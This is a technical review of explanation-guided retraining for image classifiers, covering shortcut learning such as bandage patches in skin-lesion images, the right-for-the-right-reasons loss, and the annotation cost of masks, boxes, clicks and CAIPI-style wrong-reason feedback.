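# What Explanation-Guided Retraining Costs in Annotation, and Cheaper Sources of Feedback

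## Shortcuts, explanations and what retraining needs from an annotator

An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, but the labels don't show which part of each picture justifies them. If some other feature appears with a label often enough, the classifier can score well by using that feature instead, which researchers call a shortcut. Explanation-guided retraining is a family of methods for correcting this, in which a person looks at an explanation of the model's predictions and indicates which evidence it should not have used. Further training then uses this feedback along with the labels. Giving the feedback takes time, often an expert's, and the methods differ widely in how much feedback they need.

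### The bandage example

A widely used medical example comes from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection of skin-lesion photographs. Many benign lesions have a brightly coloured patch beside them, but malignant ones almost never do. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) identifies the patches as colour calibration charts and reports them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and none of 2,506 malignant ones. Other researchers call them bandages. For *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) built a smaller training set with the same flaw. It has 1,800 images of each class, with bandages in half of the benign images and only ten of the malignant ones.

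Predicting "benign" when there is a bandage and "malignant" when there isn't gives the right answer for 2,690 of those 3,600 training images, about 75%, without using the lesion at all. Of the 910 images with a bandage, 900 are benign. A model that uses the lesion only when there is no bandage therefore loses almost no training accuracy.

It loses almost nothing in ordinary testing either, because practitioners usually make a test set by holding back a random share of the same collection, where bandages also go with benign lesions. With the proportions above, malignant lesions with bandages make up fewer than 0.3% of the images, so a model could misclassify every one of them and lose less than a third of a percentage point of accuracy. In the version that Nauta and colleagues used, no malignant lesion appeared with a bandage, so no score on the held-back images could have exposed the fault.

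The researchers exposed the shortcut by pasting patches into 361 malignant test images. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it flagged, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same areas with artificial skin changed the predictions far less, so the drop was not simply due to the patches covering important parts of the image. The classifier had also learned something about lesions, since it still classified 79% of benign images correctly after the researchers painted out the patches, down from 99.9%.

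A repaired model can even score lower than the faulty one on ordinary test accuracy. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) compares a skin-lesion model before and after feedback on its explanations. The original model was more accurate on test images with the patches left in, but the corrected model was more accurate once they were removed.

The usual remedy is to report accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, call these combinations groups. The bandage problem has four: benign with a bandage, benign without, malignant with, and malignant without. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest:

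$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct predictions in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}$$

On a test set where bandages were equally common in both classes, Koebler and colleagues' original model averaged 74% accuracy across the four groups but only 23% on the worst one. The other three groups must have averaged about 91%, which is roughly the accuracy the model would have had on an ordinary test set. A similar gap appeared outside medicine when Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

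### Attribution maps

Worst-group accuracy can reveal the problem only if someone already suspects the bandage, because they have to define the groups first. An attribution map can raise that suspicion by showing how much each part of an input contributed to the model's prediction, usually as a heat map over the image. If the map for a "benign" prediction highlights the bandage and not the lesion, the model has probably used the wrong evidence. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, note that the same idea works for data other than images, such as a loan application, where the map becomes a list of how much salary, job and age each contributed.

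There are several ways to compute an explanation map. An input gradient measures how fast the model's output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. LIME alters chunks of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarse map that has to be enlarged to match the image. Speed matters if the maps are used in training. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that explaining a small digit image on a laptop took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with input gradients.

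Explanation methods do not always agree, which affects the annotator's feedback. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) trained a network on digit images with a square in one corner that indicated the digit. The network's accuracy collapsed when the square stopped matching the digit, so it was clearly using the square. Yet one of its Grad-CAM maps, shown as a representative example, did not highlight the square. An annotator shown only that map would have found nothing to correct.

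### The loop: select, explain, obtain, revise

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, used explanations to collect feedback and called this explanatory interactive learning. Friedrich and colleagues divide it into four steps, which are as follows for the skin-lesion classifier.

1. **Select.** The system picks an image, at random or because some rule suggests that feedback on it would be informative.
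2. **Explain.** The model predicts a label, say "benign", and the system displays an attribution map for that prediction.
3. **Obtain.** A dermatologist checks both the label and the map, and corrects whichever is wrong.
4. **Revise.** The engineer's software converts the correction into something the model can train on, and retrains it.

The cycle repeats until the annotation budget runs out or the model is good enough. The feedback Teso and Kersting ask for depends on whether the label and the explanation are right. If both are right, the annotator gives no feedback. If the label is wrong, the annotator supplies the correct one and can ignore the explanation. The new case is a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons, such as when the model correctly calls a lesion benign but does so because of the bandage. Relabeling the image cannot correct this, so the annotator marks the parts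 of the image that the explanation wrongly treats as relevant.

That mark can be used to make counterexamples, which are copies of the image with the same label but with the marked piece randomised or replaced. If the bandage area varies while the label stays the same, the bandage no longer helps predict the label. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tried this on clothing images with misleading decoy pixels. Test accuracy rose from 48% to 82% with one counterexample per training image and to 85% with three. Penalising the explanations themselves also gave 85%. The annotator was simulated and correctly marked every wrongly used component.

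Many published experiments shorten the loop in a similar way. In their main comparison, Friedrich and colleagues gave every training image its feedback mask in advance. That is a reasonable way to test the revise step, but it gives little indication of what to expect in a project with a limited budget.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

The penalty that Schramowski and colleagues used was adapted from Ross and colleagues. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and theirs has three terms:

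$$L = \text{right answers} + \lambda_1 \times \text{right reasons} + \lambda_2 \times \text{regular}$$

The subscript $n$ indexes images, $k$ indexes classes and $d$ indexes pixels. The "right answers" term is the usual cross-entropy, $-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}$, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. It is small when the true class gets a high probability. The "regular" term, $\sum_i \theta_i^2$, is also standard and discourages large values of the model parameters $\theta$.

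The "right reasons" term is the new part:

$$\text{right reasons} = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2, \qquad \text{with } g_{nd} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}$$

$A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The pixel's value is $x_{nd}$, and the input gradient at that pixel is $g_{nd}$. The term adds $g_{nd}^2$ to the loss for each pixel marked 1 and nothing for the rest. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels rather than enlarge those of relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. They used the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over classes because it gave slightly more stable results than the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability alone.

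A four-pixel image whose true label is "benign" can illustrate the penalty. Pixels 1 and 2 show the lesion, pixel 3 shows plain skin, and pixel 4 shows a bandage. Each pixel has the value 1. A simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability of "benign" with the logistic function. The table compares two such models, using the mask $A = (0, 0, 0, 1)$ and the penalty before it is multiplied by $\lambda_1$.

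| | Bandage model | Lesion model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on pixels 1 to 4 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0.8, 0, 0.2 |
| Total score | 2 | 2 |
| Probability of "benign" | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| "Right answers" term | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Gradient at pixel 4 | −1.52 | −0.15 |
| "Right reasons" penalty | 2.32 | 0.023 |

With two classes, the gradient at a pixel is its weight times (1 − 2 × 0.88), or about −0.76 times the weight. Both models give the same answer with the same confidence, so the cross-entropy cannot separate them. The penalty is a hundred times larger for the bandage model. (The same formula has an odd consequence: if a model gives both classes exactly 50%, every gradient is zero and so is the penalty, whatever the mask.)

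The setting $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms have similar magnitudes, which gives about 0.05 for the bandage model above. They used 1,000 in most of their own experiments. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the penalty outweighs the cross-entropy and the model predicts no better than chance. Tuning $\lambda_1$ for accuracy on held-out data would be a mistake, since those data usually contain the same shortcut.

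The loss worked as intended on digit images with misleading grey squares. Test accuracy was 55% without feedback and 96% with every square masked, which matched the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits. Results on skin-lesion images are mixed. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) applied the loss to the ISIC images in *Interpretations are Useful*, and AUC, a ranking score where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on patch-free test images. Memory limits had restricted them to small batches and a narrow search over settings, so this may have been a poor test of the method. Koebler and colleagues later used the same loss to improve worst-group accuracy on their bandage images.

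A more basic weakness is that the penalty acts only at the training images. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained a small network whose gradient along a forbidden feature was close to zero at every training point, but its predictions still varied with that feature between those points. Removing this dependence required strongly smoothing the whole model, which can reduce accuracy. A clean attribution map after retraining is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model has stopped using the feature. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) also found that maps can look better without the model's behaviour changing.

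### What the annotator supplies, and what it costs

The mask $A$ is the only part of the loss that the annotator supplies. The labels come with the dataset, the model computes the probabilities and gradients, and an engineer sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the mask has 50,176 yes/no entries, though in practice a person draws an outline and software fills it in. Ross and colleagues' loss does not need a mask for every image, because an image with an empty mask adds no penalty.

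The masks must be correct. If the annotator of the four-pixel image marked pixel 1, part of the lesion, instead of the bandage, the penalty would be 0 for the bandage model and 0.58 for the lesion model, so retraining would push the model towards the shortcut.

The total cost of feedback has three parts:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{fixed costs} + (\text{number of pieces of feedback} \times \text{unit cost})$$

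The unit cost is the time or money needed for one piece of feedback. It depends heavily on the tool. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) cites times from 24 to 95 seconds per image for different ways of marking regions. The unit cost also depends on who gives the feedback, and Koebler and colleagues consider image-by-image feedback too slow for specialists such as doctors.

The number of examples an expert has to explain is partly a choice. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian et al., 2026) works with networks of linked data points instead of images. It caps the number of examples an expert will explain and then tries to pick the most useful ones.

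Some of the work is the same however many examples annotators correct. Somebody must first discover the shortcut, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats detection as a precondition of any repair. Somebody must also check that the repair worked, which requires test images from the rare group, such as malignant lesions with bandages. Ten such images would be too few, because each one would change the measured accuracy for that group by ten points.

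More work on set-up can reduce the other parts. Rieger and colleagues wrote a rule to produce masks instead of drawing them by hand. The rule split each image into segments and picked out those whose colour differed strongly from skin. After that, each additional mask took almost no work. But when Nauta and colleagues reused those masks, they found that some did not fully cover the patches and had to enlarge them, so the masks still needed checking.

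Feedback comes in three main forms. A mask marks which pixels of one image are relevant or irrelevant, such as those showing the bandage. A wrong-reason mark is a yes/no judgement of whether the model used the wrong evidence on one example, or on one highlighted piece of it, and doesn't require the annotator to draw an outline. A concept direction is a vector in the model's internal activations that represents "bandage" in general, so one vector can cover every image that contains a bandage.

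## Marking image regions: masks, boxes and coarser outlines

An annotator can mark a region of an image by tracing its outline, drawing a box around it or clicking on it. By the usual estimates, tracing takes more than a minute per object, a box about seven seconds and a click two or three. These timings come from projects that built datasets for finding and outlining objects, not from people correcting a classifier's explanations. They exclude the time an annotator would first spend looking at an attribution map.

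### How long each kind of mark takes

The standard time estimate for drawing a mask comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which crowd workers outlined 2.5 million objects. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports a little over 22 hours per 1,000 outlines, or about 79 seconds each. That is the time for one worker to trace one object once. It excludes the training task, which only about one in three workers passed, as well as the time three to five other workers spent judging each outline and the time spent redoing poor ones. It also excludes the roughly 30,000 hours workers spent finding the objects, compared with about 55,000 hours for tracing them.

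Boxes used to be slow to draw as well. The annotator dragged a rectangle between two imagined corners and then adjusted its sides, which took a median of 25.5 seconds, plus 9 seconds for someone to check the result. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) instead asked annotators to click the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points. This took 7 seconds, and object detectors trained on the new boxes were as accurate as those trained on the old ones. They describe the method as five times faster, but their baseline includes the separate check, which they replaced with one hidden test image in every batch of ten. Drawing alone became about three and a half times faster.

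Later studies broadly support the 7-second figure. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports an average of 7.4 seconds per box on a much larger collection, where annotators drew 90% of the boxes with extreme clicking. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports averages of 6.29 to 11.59 seconds across several datasets, though some of those boxes already existed and only needed review.

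*What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) is the main source on clicks. Workers needed a median of 2.4 seconds to click on the first object of a class and 0.9 seconds for each further one. A freehand squiggle over the object took 10.9 seconds. The single clicks landed on a pixel of a different class 7.2% of the time.

Bearman and colleagues put the total annotation time per image at 23.3 seconds for clicking on every object and 239.7 seconds for outlining every object, a tenfold difference. Both totals include 18.5 seconds for stating which of 20 classes are absent, but someone retraining a classifier already has those labels. Without that step, clicking takes about 5 seconds and outlining about 221, a more than fortyfold difference.

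Annotators can also mark a region by answering yes/no questions. In *From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022), they said whether a given point lay on a given object, taking 0.8 seconds per question. Collecting fifty usable points per image took about a minute, compared with 216 seconds for outlines. A segmentation model trained on these points performed 96% as well as one trained on full masks.

| Mark | Time | Source |
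|---|---|---|
| Outline of one object | 79 s, tracing only | Lin and colleagues |
| Box dragged between corners | 25.5 s, plus 9 s to check | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| Freehand squiggle | 10.9 s | Bearman and colleagues |
| Box from four clicks | 7 s | Papadopoulos and colleagues |
| First click on a class | 2.4 s | Bearman and colleagues |
| Yes/no answer about one point | 0.8 s | *From colouring-in to pointillism* |

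Mask times vary much more than box times because they depend on how hard the edge is to follow. For *GRASP* (2025), a study of aerial and satellite images, five students traced outlines at about 30 seconds per image, while five others drew boxes and points at about 3 seconds. *Let Human Sketches Help* (2025) reports about 60 minutes for the mask of a camouflaged object and about 3 seconds for its box. Drawing a box may therefore be ten times faster than tracing a mask, or a thousand times faster, so timing a few dozen of a project's own images would help in setting its budget.

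Published speed-ups also call for some caution. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* examines one that compares 34 seconds per mask, measured with a newer correction tool, with 108 seconds for COCO's outlines. The 108 seconds is an estimate scaled up from the number of corners in each outline, and it is well above the 79 seconds derived from COCO's records. The same people also did not use both tools.

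### Outlining the object or outlining the artifact

The annotator also has to decide what to mark. An object mask covers the region that should determine the label, such as the skin lesion, and everything outside it counts as irrelevant. An artifact mask covers the bandage, and only the bandage counts as irrelevant. With an object mask, $A$ in the right-for-the-right-reasons loss would be 1 everywhere except on the lesion, while with an artifact mask it would be 1 only on the bandage.

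An object mask rules out every background shortcut at once, because it excludes the bandage, a ruler at the edge of the frame and any other artifact outside the lesion. Annotators can therefore draw object masks before anyone knows what the shortcut is. But the masks also discourage the model from using legitimate context, such as any useful information in the skin around a lesion.

An artifact mask does not cover the surrounding context, but somebody has to find the artifact first. A model trained with the mask may also switch to another artifact, for example from bandages to rulers. However, only images that contain the artifact need a mask. In the training set of Koebler and colleagues, 910 of the 3,600 images contain the artifact, while all of them contain a lesion.

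Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of mask directly. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and added a bright 4-by-4-pixel square to a corner of each picture. The corner was random in one version of the dataset and determined by the class in the other. They trained one network on labels alone, one with masks of the clothing and one with masks of the squares. For the two networks trained with masks, they penalised the Grad-CAM maps according to the masks.

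Masks of the squares (artifact masks) produced better maps than object masks. Hagos and colleagues used the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well each map overlapped the clothing. With random corners, the score was 0.27 without feedback, 0.44 with object masks and 0.65 with artifact masks. With class-specific corners, it was 0.21, 0.44 and 0.70. They conclude that artifact masks are the more valuable feedback.

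That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Both kinds of feedback reduced classification accuracy. With squares in class-specific corners, it fell from 88.0% to 86.2% with artifact masks and to 84.5% with object masks. The test pictures also contained squares, so these scores can't show whether the networks had stopped using them. Even without feedback, the network's maps barely overlapped the squares (0.04 to 0.05), so it is unclear how much of a shortcut there was to correct. The paper also gives only one loss, which penalises attribution inside the mask. It doesn't explain how this loss was reversed for the object masks, where attribution inside the mask is desirable.

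The experiment also doesn't show which kind of mask is quicker to draw, because Hagos and colleagues simulated perfect masks and didn't time any annotators. A 16-pixel square is much easier to mark than a shirt, but a bandage and a lesion might take about the same time.

### Rao and colleagues' test of boxes

A box around an object is a rough object mask that always includes some background. The main test of whether such rough regions are good enough is *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* by Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023). They trained classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, whose photographs can have several labels each, and then trained them further with boxes. They compared four losses, several attribution methods, and attribution maps from different depths of the network. To save computing time, they used the map for only one of the classes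 present in an image at each training step.

As in the right-for-the-right-reasons loss, training adds a penalty on the map to the classification loss, here with the weight $\lambda_{\text{loc}}$. To define the penalty, let $M_{hw}$ be 1 if the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$ lies inside a box for the chosen class, and 0 otherwise. (This is the reverse of $A$, which was 1 for irrelevant pixels.) Let $a_{hw}$ be the positive part of the attribution at that pixel, and $\hat{a}_{hw}$ the same value divided by the largest one in the map, so that it lies between 0 and 1. For an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, the two losses that matter most here are:

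$$\mathcal{L}_{L_1} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|M_{hw} - \hat{a}_{hw}\right| \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Energy}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,a_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} a_{hw}}$$

The L1 loss compares the attribution map with the box pixel by pixel. It reaches zero only when the attribution fills the box evenly and is absent everywhere else. The Energy loss is the negative of the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box. It reaches its minimum of −1 whenever all positive attribution is inside the box, however it is spread.

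A row of six pixels shows the difference. The bird occupies pixels 1 and 2, and the other four are water. An annotator draws a box over pixels 1 to 4, so half of the box is background. The table gives both losses for three possible attribution maps, first with this box and then with a looser one that also includes pixel 5. Lower losses are better.

| Attribution map | L1, box 1–4 | Energy, box 1–4 | L1, box 1–5 | Energy, box 1–5 |
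|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird only (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.50 | −1 |
| Bird and nearby water (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0.17 | −1 |
| Bird and pixel 5 (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.50 | −0.67 | 0.33 | −1 |

With the first box, the L1 loss is lowest for the map that includes the water, so training pushes the model towards using background inside the box. The Energy loss is the same for the first two maps, so the choice between them depends on the classification loss. With the looser box, the L1 loss is an even worse guide, because it is now lower for a map that includes pixel 5 than for one that covers the bird alone. The Energy loss does not reward using pixel 5, but it no longer penalises it either, so if a bandage were there, the model could keep using it without increasing this loss.

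The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and the share of attribution inside the boxes, unsurprisingly, since it maximises that share. The L1 loss did best on intersection over union, which is the area shared by the attribution map and the box divided by the total area they cover. A more independent check used the pixel-level masks available for some VOC test images. For every network and layer compared, a larger share of the attribution inside the boxes fell on the object itself with the Energy loss than with L1.

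The gains depended a lot on the network. With B-cos networks, whose design makes the explanation part of the computation, the Energy loss put 71.7% of the attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score (which balances missed labels against false ones) of 79.4%. ResNet-50, an ordinary image network, reached 55.8% with an F1 score of 69.0%.

Improving the maps usually lowers classification performance somewhat. Rao and colleagues found some settings where both improved, including one where the share inside the box rose by 7.2 points and F1 by 1.4 points. But they report a trade-off overall, as one would expect when the test photographs have the same kinds of background as the training photographs.

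**Looser boxes.** To imitate careless annotation, they enlarged the training boxes by 10, 25 and 50% and scored the maps against the original boxes. Results got steadily worse with the L1 loss but hardly changed with the Energy loss, even at 50%. With the Energy loss, then, annotators could draw boxes on ordinary photographs quickly and loosely. The experiment doesn't cover the case in the last row of the table, where a looser box takes in a known artifact, such as a bandage right beside a lesion. Tight boxes would be safer there.

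The most useful result for a small budget is that boxes on just 1% of the VOC training set, or 25 images, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23.0 points, while F1 fell by only 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images gave results close to those with boxes on all of them. Assuming 7 seconds per box and 2.7 objects per image, boxes for 25 images would take about eight minutes to draw, compared with an hour and a half for outlines at 80 seconds each.

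The 23 points are the best case, from a B-cos network trained with the Energy loss. With 25 images, intersection over union rose by at most 1.4 points, and in that case F1 fell by 2.5 points. Rao and colleagues used values of $\lambda_{\text{loc}}$ a hundred times larger for the Energy loss when boxes were scarce. Otherwise, a term that applies to one image in a hundred would have had little influence on training.

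### Whether boxes removed a background shortcut

VOC and COCO have no planted shortcut, so Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of the waterbird problem, to test whether the boxes changed what a model relies on. Every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water, while in the test set each kind of bird is equally common on both. They used a random 1% of the boxes and averaged over four runs. They also gave the validation set the same perfect shortcut as the training set, so they could not use the rare groups to pick a good model, as would be the case in many real projects.

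In their main result, the Energy loss raised a B-cos network's worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% for the L1 loss. The Energy loss also raised overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%.

They also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background instead of the bird and the region outside the box became the relevant one. In this version, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. A general bias toward the middle of the picture could not explain both improvements, so the boxes seem to have steered the model.

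The headline number is for waterbirds on land, which the paper calls the worst group, but the B-cos network did even worse on landbirds on water, both before and after. The full results cover both groups. All figures are percentages for the Energy loss.

| Network, and layer where the loss acts | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | 37.2 → 40.4 | 43.4 → 56.1 | 37.2 → 40.4 |
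| X-DNN (a ResNet variant), input | 39.8 → 47.0 | 38.6 → 49.2 | 38.6 → 47.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, input | 39.6 → 42.4 | 53.7 → 47.9 | 39.6 → 42.4 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, final layer | 39.6 → 56.1 | 53.7 → 60.7 | 39.6 → 56.1 |

By the usual definition of worst-group accuracy, the B-cos network improved by about 3 points, not 13. The ordinary ResNet-50 with the loss at its final layer had the best result in the table, a gain of more than 16 points, although its four runs varied by about 7 points. With the loss at the input, the same network got worse at classifying waterbirds on land. The choice of where to apply the loss evidently matters as much as the boxes do, and a project without test images from the rare groups could not tell which setting to choose.

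Even the best of these results is low, since guessing between the two classes would give 50%. Accuracy on birds in front of their usual background stayed above 96% for every network in the table, so the gap between the easy and hard groups was around 40 points or more. The boxes reduced the models' dependence on the background but were far from removing it. Rao and colleagues used only 1% of the boxes, so the experiment doesn't show whether more would have closed the gap.

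### Later evidence on boxes

*AIM* (2025) cites the finding that a few boxes provide much of the benefit as a way to cut annotation costs. Its own method learns masks without any annotation, on the grounds that boxes can be expensive and imperfect.

*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) confirms that boxes can improve attribution maps, but its results are less encouraging for small numbers of boxes. The method adds a small gate to the network's last feature map, trains the gate to open inside the box and close outside it, and passes the classification through the gate. Training never penalises the attribution map, so Grad-CAM serves as a separate check. On a set of bird photographs, the score for how well the map locates the bird rose from 0.584 to 0.715 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy stayed at about 75%.

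In a test of an earlier version of the same method, boxes on 10% of the training images (400 images) raised the score from 0.588 to 0.631, while using all the boxes raised it to 0.663. The smaller set therefore gave a little over half of the gain, whereas Rao and colleagues had found nearly all of it. The methods, images and scores all differ, so neither figure is a safe forecast for a new project. A more prudent plan is to start with 10% of the boxes and then check whether adding more still helps.

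Liang and colleagues also trained with each image given the box from another image, and this still produced about a quarter of the improvement. Some of the boxes' effect on a map therefore doesn't depend on correct placement, so a before-and-after comparison will overstate the value of the annotator's work.

In the same study, Liang and colleagues tested two simpler ways to use the boxes. Cropping the images to the bird lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.8% and barely improved the maps. Blacking out everything outside the box lowered accuracy only to 72.3%, but improved the maps no more than cropping did.

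Boxes also helped on medical images, where the target is often small and off-centre. With radiologists' boxes on one chest X-ray collection, the share of attribution inside the marked abnormalities rose from 0.147 to 0.263 with the gate, and to 0.402 when the loss acted directly on the map. But the gate made the bird maps slightly worse with ConvNeXt-T, a more recent network design.

### What a region cannot express

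A model may depend on the background even when its attribution map concentrates on the object. Liang and colleagues found this with photographs of cats and dogs whose backgrounds matched the species during training. After training with the loss on the map, about 62% of the attribution was on the animal. But the model's accuracy was at chance, between 50 and 52%, on animals shown without their backgrounds, and swapping the background changed 74% of its predictions and just as many of the gated version's.

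One likely reason is that each position in a late layer combines information from a wide area of the image. The map can highlight the dog's position even though the features there also encode the surrounding grass. Restricting attribution to a marked region therefore doesn't necessarily stop the model from using pixels outside it.

Some shortcuts have no location for an annotator to outline. If one hospital's scanner gives its images a slight tint, and that hospital sees more malignant cases, a model can learn to associate the tint with malignancy. The tint is in every pixel, including those of the lesion. Dembinsky and colleagues built such a shortcut by tinting whole images according to their class. Training on the object alone, which had worked well against a coloured patch in the corner, gave weaker and less consistent gains against the tint, because the object is still tinted after it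 is cut out.

Shortcuts that overlap the object are also hard to separate from it with a mask. If a ruler lies across a lesion, an object mask includes part of the ruler, and the model can keep using it. An artifact mask around the ruler also covers some of the lesion, so training penalizes the model for using evidence it should use. An exact outline of the ruler covers less of the lesion, but it takes longer to draw and can't recover what the ruler hides. Boxes make both problems worse. For example, a box around a diagonal ruler may contain most of the lesion.

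## Marking single examples as right for the wrong reason

A wrong-reason mark requires no drawing, but it carries much less information than a mask because it records only one yes/no judgment instead of one for every pixel. If a dermatologist marks a "benign" prediction as right for the wrong reason, the mark doesn't indicate whether the problem was a bandage, a ruler or the tint of the photograph.

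Treating everything the attribution map highlights as a mistake would not work either. The skin-lesion classifier that Nauta and colleagues tested used both the lesion and the patches, so its maps could highlight both. Penalizing the whole highlighted area would then discourage the model from using the lesion. Distinguishing valid features from invalid ones requires more feedback. CAIPI cuts the explanation into pieces and collects feedback on which ones should not count. Counterfactual knowledge distillation edits the image and collects feedback on whether its class has really changed.

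### CAIPI: clicking the wrong pieces

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso and Kersting, 2019) describes CAIPI as a way to add explanation feedback to almost any classifier. CAIPI normally uses LIME, whose linear model is limited to a few pieces of the image, and the annotator sees those pieces highlighted.

For a benign lesion with a bandage, one round might go like this:

1. The classifier predicts "benign", and LIME highlights four pieces: two on the bandage, one on the lesion and one on the skin.
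2. The dermatologist agrees with the label and clicks the two bandage pieces.
3. For each clicked piece, the software makes $c$ copies of the photograph with that piece altered and the label "benign" kept. If $c$ is 3, that gives six new images.
4. The software adds the copies to the training data and retrains the classifier.

If $w_j$ is the weight LIME gives to piece $j$, the correction is the set

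$$C = \{\,j : |w_j| > 0 \text{ and the annotator considers piece } j \text{ irrelevant}\,\}$$

and the method produces $c \times |C|$ new images. One way to alter a piece is to copy in the same piece from another image of the same class, but that would be a poor choice here, because half of the benign images also have bandages. Each copy also changes only one clicked piece, so all six would still show half of the bandage. Altering the clicked pieces together would make more sense.

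Teso and Kersting justify the copies by considering a linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. Suppose its score is $w_1 \times \text{lesion} + w_2 \times \text{bandage}$, and two copies have the same lesion value but bandage values of 0.2 and 0.9. If both lie exactly on the margin, their scores are equal, so $0.7\,w_2 = 0$ and the bandage has no effect on the score. The argument doesn't apply to copies beyond the margin, whose scores can still differ.

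That gap matters for the bandage problem. Suppose a dermatologist corrected all 900 bandaged benign images in the training set of Koebler and colleagues, and the software added one completely bandage-free copy of each. The absence of a bandage would no longer suggest malignancy, since 1,800 benign and 1,790 malignant images would lack one. But 900 of the 910 images with a bandage would still be benign. Classifying by the bandage alone would be correct for 60% of the training images, down from 75%, so the copies would weaken the shortcut without removing it.

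Removing the rest would require malignant images with bandages, which CAIPI has no obvious way to produce. When the model calls a lesion malignant because the image has no bandage, LIME has no bandage to highlight and the dermatologist has none to click.

### What the CAIPI experiments tested

The best-known CAIPI result is a large gain in accuracy on clothing images with decoy pixels. The shade of the decoys depended on the class, and the counterexamples replaced it with random shades. Some copies therefore had another class's shade, which contradicts the shortcut more directly than deleting a bandage does. The experiment also used a correction for every training image. Even at five seconds each, correcting the usual 60,000 training images would take more than 80 hours.

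A second experiment used 5-by-5 colour grids whose labels fitted two rules equally well, so only the corrections could show which rule was intended. With corrections, a linear classifier that favours few features moved towards the chosen rule. Corrections had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many features, because it kept using both rules. In a third experiment, on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, corrections improved the match between the highlighted words and the relevant ones.

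Software supplied all of these corrections and identified the wrongly highlighted pieces without error. The paper's only human participants were 17 students, who watched a model learn to classify 3-by-3 images and then said whether they trusted it. When the explanations became correct, 65% believed the model had learned the right rule, compared with 12% when the explanations stayed wrong. The students made no corrections, so the study didn't measure how quickly or accurately people make them.

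In the preprint, Teso and Kersting also warn that explanations from a barely trained model can be arbitrarily bad and may draw the annotator's attention to irrelevant details. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds and collecting only labels.

In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) built an interface for medical images with separate buttons for predictions that are right for the right reasons, right for the wrong reasons, or wrong. The wrong-reasons button opens a drawing mode in which the user marks the correct region, so using it still involves annotating regions. The software then cuts out that region, resizes, rotates and moves it, and adds the result as a new training image.

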